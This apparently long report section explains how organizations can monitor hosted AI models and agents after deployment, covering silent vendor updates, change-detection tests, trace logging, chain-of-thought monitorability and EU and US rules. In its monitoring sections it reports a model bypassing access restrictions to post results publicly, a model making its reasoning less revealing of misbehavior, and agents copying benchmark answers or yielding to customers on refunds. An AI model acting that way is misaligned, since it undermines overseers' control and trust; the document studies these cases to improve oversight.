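### Changes and faults that customers could not see

A hosted model can also change after a customer has tested it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first draft, accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

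Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the first test was prime. A model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime" would score far worse without losing any ability. In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which the researchers counted as a failure. The researchers later added numbers that were not prime and still reported a fall, from 84% to 51%. These results are a poor measure of whether GPT-4 had become less capable, but the formatting marks would still have caused problems for a customer whose software ran the generated code automatically.

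Vendors can also miss a bad update in their own tests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering and agreeable. It finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later said that its offline tests and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. When deciding whether to approve releases, OpenAI used no test specifically for flattery.

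Faults in the surrounding systems can take longer to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that affected its Claude models. One sent some requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third sometimes made the model choose badly among possible next tokens. Users began to report worse answers in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began.

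In spring 2026, three changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, work worse. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic said this made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). On April 16, it added an instruction to write less, which made the model's code worse. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

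The table gives the time from the start of each problem to the first fix and to a public explanation. The dates come from Anthropic's accounts, the press report on Claude Code, and status notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

| Problem | Began | First fix | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | 30 days later | 35 days later |
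| Corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | 8 days | 23 days |
| Faulty choice of tokens | August 26, 2025 | 9 days | 14 days |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | 34 days | 50 days |
| Deleted reasoning | March 26, 2026 | 15 days | 28 days |
| Instruction to write less | April 16, 2026 | 4 days | 7 days |

These faults all come from one company that chose to publish details, so they don't show how common such faults are elsewhere. They do suggest that a customer should not wait for the vendor's notice. With 25 random checks a day, the benefits office would detect a rise in its error rate from 2% to 6% in about five working days. Anthropic took longer than that to publish every explanation except perhaps the last.

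Smaller faults are much harder for a customer to notice. The misrouting initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If the office's sorter had a similar fault and got every affected letter wrong, its error rate would rise only from 2% to about 2.8%. The misrouting later affected 16% of requests in its worst hour. It also affected some customers more than others, because once a user's request went to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. It was far less common for customers who reached the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

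Anthropic says its tests missed the loss of quality in 2025, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. It says its privacy rules also slowed detection by limiting engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the problem. InfoQ (2026) reports that in 2026 many Anthropic staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems and to have more staff use the public builds.

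### Detecting a change from outside

A customer can look for such changes by sending the model the same inputs repeatedly. For the letter sorter, this could work as follows:

1. The office saves 500 old letters for which clerks have recorded the correct answers.
2. It sends them to the sorter several times in the first week to measure normal variation. Suppose that two runs typically differ on about five verdicts.
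3. It sends them again every week, with the same settings and through the same product that handles the real mail.
4. It investigates if at least 12 verdicts differ from the first week's. If the model hasn't changed, this happens by chance about once every three and a half years.

Suppose that one week 20 verdicts differ. The model has almost certainly changed, since an unchanged model would produce a difference that large less than once in a million runs. Of the 20 letters, the sorter now gets 14 wrong that it used to get right and six right that it used to get wrong, so its errors rise from 10 to 18. But if each changed verdict were equally likely to be an improvement or a new error, at least 14 of the 20 would be new errors about 6% of the time. The office therefore does not yet know that the model is worse, and clerks should check a fresh batch of letters.

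A set of mostly borderline letters would reveal smaller changes, because the verdicts on those letters switch first. But it would greatly overstate the error rate, so the office should use it only to detect that something has changed.

The fixed letters can also help the office find the cause of a problem. If errors rise in the live mail but not in the fixed letters, the mail or the rules have probably changed. If they rise in both, the vendor is the more likely cause.

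Written answers are harder to compare because a model can word the same answer in many ways. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) take several answers to each prompt from two sources and measure whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do. They then shuffle the answers between the sources and measure again to find out how large a difference could arise by chance. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across various alterations to a model, such as compressing it to save memory. When the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the model files Meta had published.

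A customer of a closed model can check whether the model has changed by comparing its current answers with answers saved when the customer accepted it, since there are no published files to compare. This check can be much more sensitive if the vendor returns token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that the probabilities for a single output token were enough to detect one additional step of training.

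All of these methods detect differences, which may be harmless, and they can miss a fault that depends on how people use the product. For example, the bug of March 26, 2026 affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so fresh requests could not have triggered it. A test that sent requests directly to the model would have missed all three of that spring's problems, because they were in Claude Code, the tool around the model.

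Records of real use can reveal some of these faults. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her analysis, but InfoQ finds that the symptoms match closely.

### How much old evidence survives an update

When the vendor replaces the sorter with a new version, the old error rate may no longer apply, but the correct answers that clerks recorded are still useful. If the office has saved 1,000 checked letters, it can run the new version on them and count the errors immediately. If it had checked enough letters to show that grave errors are very rare, it could reuse those too, and the retest would take only computing time.

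The old letters must still resemble the current mail, and the rules must be the same as when the answers were recorded. For example, some of those answers would be wrong after the new appeals deadline in May. The vendor must also not have used these letters to tune the new version.

The office can't repeat the test if it deleted the scans, or if the result depended on a conversation between the model and a person. In either case, it has to decide how much weight to give the old results. It could discard them or discount them, for instance by counting ten old checks as one new check.

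Suppose that clerks found 20 errors in 1,000 letters with the old version and have found four in 100 with the new one:

| Treatment of old checks | Estimated error rate | Standard error if the true rate is still 2% | Average estimate if the true rate is now 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 4.0% | 1.4 points | 6.0% |
| Count ten as one | 3.0% | 0.7 points | 4.0% |
| Count them fully | 2.2% | 0.4 points | 2.4% |

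Including discounted evidence from the old version makes the estimate more precise if the update changed little. If the update made the model much worse, that evidence makes the decline look smaller than it is. The right discount depends on how similar the two versions are, and the office usually has to rely on the vendor for that information.

The office should therefore discard the old results when it must show that a new version is safe enough to use, unless it has itself measured how similar the two versions are. It can do this by running both versions on the same letters. In the earlier example, the versions disagreed on 150 of 10,000 letters, so the error rate could change by at most 1.5 percentage points. The 1,000 old checks put the old version's error rate below about 3.1%, so the new version's rate should be below about 4.6%, which is still under the break-even rate of 6%. Discounted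 old results are more suitable for deciding how many new checks to plan.

An organization that judges an update by the previous version's performance can also underestimate the update. At the four health systems that tested both versions of Epic's model, the first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and the second had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92.

### What vendors disclose and why they withhold the rest

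Vendors differ greatly in how much they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores 13 major AI developers out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 40, down from 58 in the 2024 edition, though part of the fall may come from the index adding companies and criteria. The developers were especially secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. A high score is a reason to expect answers from a vendor, but it doesn't measure how accurately the vendor's model will sort a benefits office's letters.

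*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists the reasons companies give in court for withholding information. They argue that the information is a trade secret, that releasing it would violate users' privacy, or that producing it would be too expensive or technically impossible. They also argue that a general description of the method, or the developer's own validation studies, should be enough.

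Some of these reasons are sound. A vendor can reasonably protect its model from competitors, and it should not show the office another customer's letters. But it can still disclose the date of an update, the number of requests that a fault affected, and what it counts as an error in its tests. Cost is a better objection to a special investigation than to a request for records that the vendor already keeps.

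General descriptions can also leave out important details. In one of the court cases, a judge ordered the release of the source code for a program that analyzes DNA evidence. An audit then revealed that the program excluded some weakly informative parts of the DNA, which the documentation did not make apparent. This exclusion was later shown to make the program overestimate the likelihood of guilt. Courts still rarely order such access. They refused to order disclosure of the source code for TrueAllele, a similar program, in 21 of 24 cases.

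### Contract terms and independent audits

A customer can ask for information before it pays, which puts it in a better position than someone who goes to court after a harm. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic hospitals, recommends requiring a model card, a standard summary of a model's intended users, its limits, and its results for different groups. If the vendor can't say how the model performs for these groups, the hospital learns that the vendor knows little about its own product.

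For the letter sorter, the most useful terms would probably be:

- The vendor announces changes to the model, its instructions and its default settings in advance.
- The office can keep the old version for a month and run both versions on the same letters.
- The vendor reports any fault that affects quality within a few days, with its dates and the share of the office's own requests affected.
- The office may test the product, keep the results, and share them with other customers.

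Notice of every minor change would burden both the vendor and the office, so the contract could require it only for changes that alter more than an agreed share of verdicts on a fixed test set. A small office may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, but forty offices that buy the same sorter could negotiate together. The office would still need its own checks, because a contract can't make the vendor report a fault it hasn't noticed.

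An independent auditor could examine what the vendor will not show to customers. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish an audit, which usually examines a system's results after launch, from assurance, which also examines how an organization builds and manages the system. Their assurance method includes interviews with the people involved and a rubric for rating each stage of the work. They tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the method. They consider the results encouraging but early. The trials do not show whether such reviews lead to fewer errors.

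An audit's value to the office also depends on its date and scope. A report from January does not cover a version the vendor released in March, and an auditor who tests typed letters learns little about handwritten ones. The office should ask which version the auditor tested, which cases the auditor used, and whether the vendor chose those cases.

Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. Someone who can't inspect a model's internals may learn as much from unrestricted queries, enough computing power and records of past use. The benefits office already has the records, so a right to run unlimited tests could help it more than the sorter's source code would.

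## How much must be recorded about each task, especially when the model acts on its own?

To measure the sorter's error rate, the office needs only the letters, the verdicts and a clerk to check some of them. It needs to record more if the system also acts. Suppose the vendor offers an upgrade that reads each letter, opens the writer's file, looks up the relevant rules and sends a reply. Developers call such a system an agent because it takes a series of steps toward a goal with little human input. It acts through tool calls, requests to other software such as a file search or an email program. Nobody can take back a reply that has reached the wrong person, whereas a clerk who finds a missorted letter can move it to the other pile.

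### Six levels of record

The office could keep six kinds of record, from the least detailed to the most:

| Record | Question it answers that the level before cannot | Who can obtain it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | How many letters came in, and how many requests failed? | The office or the vendor | Almost nothing |
| Sampled outputs | How often is the result wrong? | The office | $5 of a clerk's time per check |
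| All inputs and outputs | What do the errors have in common? | The office | Storage, and a second copy of private data |
| Traces (each step, tool call and intermediate result) | How did the agent reach the result, and did the rules permit each step? | The office for its own files and email, the vendor for the rest | Much longer reviews |
| Written reasoning | Why did the model apparently take a step? | The vendor, which may give customers only a summary | More text to review, which may not be accurate |
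| Internal activity | Does the model's computation reveal something its text leaves out? | Whoever runs the model | Specialist research |

In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose MedLog, a standard record that hospitals would create each time an AI model runs. Its nine fields cover the time, the model version, the user, the patient, the inputs, any intermediate results, the outputs, what happened afterward, and feedback.

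One trial was in Bern, Switzerland, where a model warns intensive care doctors of organ failure. The records showed that 16.5% of its alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors are already paying close attention. A monthly total of alarms would not have shown this. The hospital then stopped sending doctors the alarms from that hour.

The inputs revealed a more dangerous problem. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 18% to 1% as their latest laboratory results became older. A doctor could mistake the falling score for a recovery. So could anyone who had only the scores, because the problem is visible only when the record includes the time of the last test. Researchers had looked for this effect during development but found only a minor one, partly because they had excluded moments when important measurements were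 missing.

A customer can keep such records without the vendor's help by having its own software log the requests it sends to the model. The office's file system and email program can also record every file the agent opens and every message it sends. These logs are better evidence of what the agent did than its own description.

Internal activity means the numbers a model computes while producing text. The research on test recognition found that a simple classifier can use them to distinguish test prompts from real ones. The office cannot get these numbers from a typical hosted model and would need specialists to interpret them, so this level is mainly for vendors and researchers.

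### When a correct result hides a forbidden step

Suppose the agent is allowed to open only the file of the person who wrote the letter. A letter from Maria Silva arrives without a claim number. The agent opens the files of three people with that name, finds the right one and sends a correct reply. A clerk who checks the reply finds no error, but the agent has exposed the private details of two other people.

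If this happens with 3% of letters, it affects 300 letters a month. Clerks would not discover it by checking replies, however many they checked. Reviewing the traces of 100 random letters would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Naveed and colleagues note that a final response can also hide loops, unnecessary tool calls and partly completed tasks.

An agent's steps matter even when it reaches the right answer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test should predict how an agent will behave later, and an unexpected shortcut may stop working when conditions change. In live use, a step can also be harmful in itself, like opening a stranger's file. The objection that only outcomes matter is right about harmless steps. The office has no reason to care whether the agent looks up the rules before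 or after it opens the file, so it can review traces against a short list of forbidden actions without prescribing the whole procedure.

The trace also has to include the instructions and limits that applied to the agent at the time. Without the rule about files, a reviewer could not tell that opening three of them was forbidden.

### How errors compound over many steps

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent can't recover from a failed step, then a task with n steps succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% reliability per step, a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time and a 50-step task 61%. For 98% of 20-step tasks to succeed, each step would have to be about 99.9% reliable.

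Agents can recover from some of their errors, and this makes a large difference:

| Share of errors the agent corrects | 20 steps succeed | 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 61% |
| Half | 90% | 78% |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 95% |

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that on two sets of scientific tasks, agents almost always made at least one failed tool call, even when they succeeded. On the three sets of tasks where the researchers examined recovery, runs in which the agent corrected an error midway were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and easier tasks may make both recovery and success more likely.

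Steps are also rarely independent. Suppose 10% of letters are bad scans on which each step fails 10% of the time, and the agent never fails on the rest. The average step is still 99% reliable, but about 91% of 20-step tasks succeed, compared with 82% if failures were independent. Because the success rate depends so much on whether the agent recovers from errors and how those errors cluster, an office should measure it by checking completed tasks rather than calculate it from a vendor's per-step figure.

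Traces help locate failures. If a task has 20 steps and 82% of tasks succeed, each step might fail 1% of the time, or one step, such as finding the right file, might fail 10% of the time while the other 19 each fail only 0.5% of the time. Cutting that one step's failure rate to 0.5% would raise the success rate to 90%. If every step fails 1% of the time, cutting any one step's failure rate to 0.5% would hardly change the success rate. Among 200 random tasks, about 36 would fail. If the traces showed that about 20 of those failed at the same step, the office would know what to ask the vendor to repair.

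### What reviewers have found in traces

Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. They used language models to search some of the logs for specific behaviors, then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. They found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. In eight cases on one benchmark, agents found the published answers online instead of working out their own.

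Tests of web agents gave a score of zero both to an agent that declined to answer and to one that leaked a user's credit card details, so the scores did not show how serious a failure was. In the benefits office, declining to answer would delay a clerk by a few minutes, but a leak would be a data breach.

The logs also helped explain failures. On two benchmarks, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed tasks. On three benchmarks, roughly 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file. Fixing those obstacles requires repairing the surrounding software, and a better model might not help.

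Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models on a test of airline customer service. The score was the share of tasks that an agent would complete in all of five attempts. By reading the logs, the researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy.
- In eight, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database or the grading was wrong.

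When the researchers left these tasks out, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents scored under 2% on the faulty ones. They developed their method by looking at tasks that nearly every agent failed, so it may have been better at finding correct work marked wrong than incorrect work marked right.

They also looked at how often a simulated customer persuaded an agent to break the policy, for example by giving an unjustified refund. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. Both models are old, but an office using newer ones would still need to know whether insistent letter writers could talk its agent into a payment.

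Most of this evidence comes from tests, where researchers can run a task repeatedly and know the right answer. It is good evidence that checking only the results misses important failures, but it doesn't show how common those failures are in offices.

### Monitoring the whole sequence of actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case from the company's internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model found a better way to train a small language model. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it also got around restrictions on outside access and posted them on a public website. Other participants in the public competition then used the method. Someone who judged only the quality of the method would have called the task a success.

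In another case, each action could look acceptable on its own while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions was no longer enough, so it paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier problem cases with the new safeguards. It reports that they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were low severity. It gives no detection rate, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat the same behavior, so the test only modestly supports the new monitor. The case for keeping the whole sequence is stronger, because a monitor can't detect a pattern across steps that weren't recorded.

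An organization also has to decide whether someone will use the record during the task or afterward. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which can stop an individual output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over longer periods to improve the system. The office needs both for its agent. Before a reply goes out, software could confirm that the address matches the letter writer's file. Someone could also review the traces each month for wasted steps or a rise in failed file searches.

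### How much written reasoning is worth as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. It can help a reviewer distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice, which may look the same in a list of actions. But the chain of thought may leave out what influenced the result.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can work out what a model did, and why, from the available record. OpenAI found that Astra was better able to control its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

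In Astra's system card, a longer safety document, OpenAI describes tests in which a second model, the monitor, answered questions about Astra's behavior, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor received only the written reasoning, only the actions and final outputs, or the full record. It did substantially better when it had the reasoning. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from the reasoning or from the full record at most lengths, but easier to monitor from the actions alone. Part of that last difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

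OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when the reasoning was longer, but it remained in some tests. In one set of health questions, the testers made a change that shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning contained a seemingly unrelated justification. A reviewer who relied on that reasoning would have misunderstood why the answers changed.

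OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is some evidence that Astra behaves better, and OpenAI's other alignment tests also suggest this. But a model that is harder to monitor could also receive fewer flags, so the count is weaker evidence than it would be if Astra were as easy to monitor as Sol.

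Customers may not get the reasoning at all. The UK's AI Security Institute found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable, although it was compressed and had more unclear phrases. The interface for users provides summaries of the reasoning, but up to 80% of these were missing in the institute's long simulated cyber tasks.

The problem could grow if developers change how models compute. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that runs data through some layers repeatedly, alarmed several safety experts. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and it is still investigating the cause.

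For the benefits office, the log of opened files matters more than the agent's reasoning. If the agent opened a stranger's file, the office has to stop it from happening again, however sensible the reasoning sounds. The office can use the reasoning to guess at the cause, then test that guess by changing the instruction or the scan and running the letter again. OpenAI likewise finds that many highly destructive actions are evident without the reasoning, but that subtle misbehavior can be hard to identify from actions alone.

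### Reasons to record less

Every trace can create a second copy of private information. If the agent opens one file per letter, the office's log will gain details from up to 10,000 files a month, and anyone with access to the log can read them. A company's agent logs can expose confidential business information in the same way. If the vendor keeps the log, the data also leave the organization. Noori and colleagues warn that detailed records could also help an attacker extract private data or copy a model.

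The storage needed depends heavily on how often the model runs. In Bern, the model updated its predictions every five minutes and generated 223,840 records for 212 patients, or more than 1,000 per patient. A system in New York that predicts missed appointments generated 2.9 million records for about 791,000 patients, fewer than four each. The Bern team saved space by storing pointers to the hospital's database instead of copies of the data. Pointers also limit the exposure of private information, but they are useful only while the database keeps the old values. If a claimant's file changes after the agent reads it, the office needs the earlier version to judge what the agent did.

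Time to read logs is usually scarcer than space to store them. The logs of Kapoor and colleagues contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, an average run would take almost six hours to read, though much of the text probably repeats. The office's traces would be shorter, but even at $20 per review, reading all 10,000 would cost $200,000 a month, ten times what the original sorter saves.

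Reviewers with too much to read may approve it without looking closely. Gaube and colleagues write that human overseers can fail to notice wrong outputs or to intervene effectively. Poorly designed oversight can also create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A clerk who has to approve 500 traces a day, for example, has too little time to check each one properly.

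A model could do the reading, but that costs money too. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools, at what it calls a "significant compute cost". Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that having leading models read very long traces several times can be too expensive, and that an evaluator on a fixed budget might learn more from additional tests, but they argue that reading a few logs closely is usually worth more than extra runs. The better choice for the office depends on what it wants to find out. With $1,000 a month, it could check 200 replies or review 50 traces. Checking 200 replies would give an error rate with half the standard error it would get from 50 traces, but only the traces can reveal forbidden steps.

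### Ways to keep the benefits at a lower cost

The office can record every trace and have people review only some of them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends random or strategic samples because reading every transcript in a large set is impractical. It suggests choosing transcripts of different lengths, tasks where the model unexpectedly failed, and cases that barely passed. It also suggests reading only the beginning and end of some transcripts, or a few turns on either side of an important moment. These shortcuts help a reviewer understand how an agent fails, but the office still needs a random sample to estimate how often it fails. A reviewer who reads only the beginning and end would also miss the agent opening a stranger's file in the middle.

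Simple software can check every trace for violations the office can define in advance. For example, it could compare the claim number on each letter with that of each file opened, and alert a clerk if the numbers differ or the letter has none. Kirgis and colleagues advise that a search for rare, serious events should above all avoid missing any, because people can quickly dismiss false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of the letters, clerks would review 100 extra traces a month, which would cost $2,000. A model judge could look for violations that are harder to define.

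Reviewing a sample reduces reviewers' work but doesn't protect privacy, because the office still holds all the records. Private aggregation addresses this by giving analysts information about groups of tasks instead of individual ones. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, works this way. A language model summarizes each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar conversations, and analysts see descriptions only of groups above a minimum size. With a similar tool, the office could learn that 140 replies about housing cited the wrong deadline without anyone seeing the letters.

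Aggregation is much less useful for investigating a single grave error than for finding common problems. One reply that sends an eviction case to the wrong address would fall below the minimum group size, and the office couldn't investigate it from a summary. The summaries may also contain mistakes. The office would therefore still need some individual records, with access limited to the few people who investigate complaints.

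Deleting detailed records after a limited time reduces the private data at risk. Summaries can be kept longer. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping full traces during a pilot or after a major update, then recording only a random sample and cases that show signs of risk. But a trace that starts only at a sign of risk misses the earlier steps. The office could avoid this by recording every trace for a few days and then deleting those with no sign of a problem, except for a random sample.

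Apart from any legal retention period, how long to keep the rest depends on how long errors take to appear. If a late payment can take up to two months to notice, deleting the trace after 30 days would often destroy the evidence before anyone complained. Keeping it for 90 days would leave about a month to investigate. Strict privacy rules can also slow an investigation, as they did with Anthropic's faults in 2025.

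The office also needs to record less if it gives the agent fewer permissions. If the file system lets the agent open only the file whose claim number is on the letter, clerks have much less reason to search traces for strangers' files. If the agent drafts replies and a clerk sends them, fewer wrong replies will go out, though the clerk's time may cancel the savings. OpenAI's model got around a restriction of this kind, so the office should also log blocked requests and occasionally test that the block works. A count of blocked requests contains no private information, and a sudden rise would be a good reason to resume keeping full traces.

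## What do laws require, and what do organizations monitor in practice?

Several laws and official guidelines require organizations to monitor the AI systems they use or sell. Almost none specify how many cases to check, how often to check them, or how bad the results must be before someone has to act. The few numbers they contain mostly concern things that are easy to count, such as how long to keep a log.

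| Rule | Whom it covers | Is it binding? | Numbers it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organizations that use high-risk AI | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Six months, the minimum time to keep logs |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Vendors of high-risk AI | Yes | None |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies that use high-impact AI | Yes | None for monitoring |
| US bank regulators' guidance on models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | No | None |
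| FDA reporting rules | Makers of medical devices, and hospitals | Yes | 30 calendar days or 10 working days to report serious harm |
| NHS guidance to adopters | Organizations that use digital health technology | Yes, according to the NHS | None |
| Australian government standard | Government agencies | "Must" for testing, "should" for alert thresholds | None |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides monitoring between the "deployer" (roughly, the adopting organization) and the "provider" (roughly, the vendor). Most of their duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment (Annex III).

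The benefits office's sorter might not count as high-risk even if the office were in the EU. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, while the sorter only affects the order in which clerks read letters. An agent that decided claims would much more clearly count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 26* summarizes the deployer's duties. A deployer must use the system according to the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation, and inform the vendor and the authorities of risks and incidents. Since the monitoring must follow the vendor's instructions, a vendor could in effect decide how closely a deployer monitors the system by including a line such as "check 200 random letters a month."

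Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. *Article 26*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, limits this duty to logs under the deployer's control and requires that the period also suit the system's purpose. In six months the office's sorter would log 60,000 letters. The office could meet this requirement by keeping those logs without checking any letters, but the logs would not show which letters the sorter got wrong.

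The European Commission's *Article 72* requires vendors to actively and systematically collect and analyze data on a system's performance after sale, throughout its lifetime. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and vendors must include a plan for it in the system's technical documentation.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made these rules more flexible. It amended the act and took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The original act required the European Commission to adopt a harmonized template for the vendor's monitoring plan. The Commission now only has to publish guidance with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027. Lawmakers left Article 26 unchanged but added it to the list of articles on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

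The amendment also postponed deployers' duties to December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028, for the products in Annex I. The first date is three months after the deadline for the guidance. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its vendor and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. A benefits office that bought a high-risk system in 2026 could therefore have almost four years before the duties applied, unless the vendor redesigned the product.

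The start date for Article 72 is less clear, because the article is outside the part of the act that lawmakers postponed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in an unofficial policy tracker, gives August 2, 2026, as the date for most products in Annex I. But Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify those products as high-risk do not apply until 2028. A vendor could reasonably argue that Article 72 does not apply to it yet.

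The amendment makes it easier to monitor a model for bias. To find out whether a model makes more errors for one ethnic group, an organization needs data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law tightly restricts. Deployers may now use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough, but they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment does not require them to look for bias.

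Vendors may also lack the information they need to comply. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the act's technical requirements into questions that a vendor of recruitment software could answer. They found that the act gives vendors limited practical guidance, and that a vendor who builds on another company's model may struggle to get the technical information it needs to show that its product complies. The deployer then has even less information. The amended act requires the vendor and the model's supplier to specify in a written agreement what information and access the supplier will provide, and adds this duty to those that authorities can enforce with fines.

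### Rules in the United States

For banks, the main document was SR 11-7, guidance from 2011 on managing the risks of quantitative models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators on April 17, replaced it. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. Under the new guidance, the frequency and scope of monitoring reports depend on the type of model, whether new data or methods are available, and the model's materiality. Materiality combines what the bank uses the model for with how much of its business the model affects.

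The regulators state that they will not criticize a bank for failing to follow the new guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management. Under the guidance, it may be enough for a bank to keep a list of the models it considers immaterial and watch for changes that would make them material.

The guidance also covers vendors' models. Even if a bank does not receive a vendor's code, data or method, the regulators consider it sound practice to compare the model's outputs with real outcomes and to keep checking its accuracy. They exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because it is new and changing quickly. A bank that uses a large language model to sort letters therefore has to decide how to monitor it under the bank's own general risk management rules.

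Federal agencies have binding rules. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to high-impact AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include ongoing monitoring, with testing and periodic human review. OMB did not define "periodic," though its previous memorandum, M-24-10, had required a human review at least once a year.

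The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers generally have 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury after learning that a device may have caused it, and hospitals have 10 working days. These deadlines don't start if a model misses a tumor and nobody notices.

The FDA also has guidelines for software that counts as a medical device. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, they emphasize prospective, statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. Such monitoring could find the missed tumor, but the FDA only recommends it.

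### Guidance from the NHS and the Australian government

The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies* (last reviewed in September 2024) describes the duties of organizations that adopt digital health technology in Great Britain. Adopters should continuously monitor a model for drift, help the developer with its own monitoring, and assess the effects of updates. They should report any safety problems they find to the developer and to the medicines and devices regulator.

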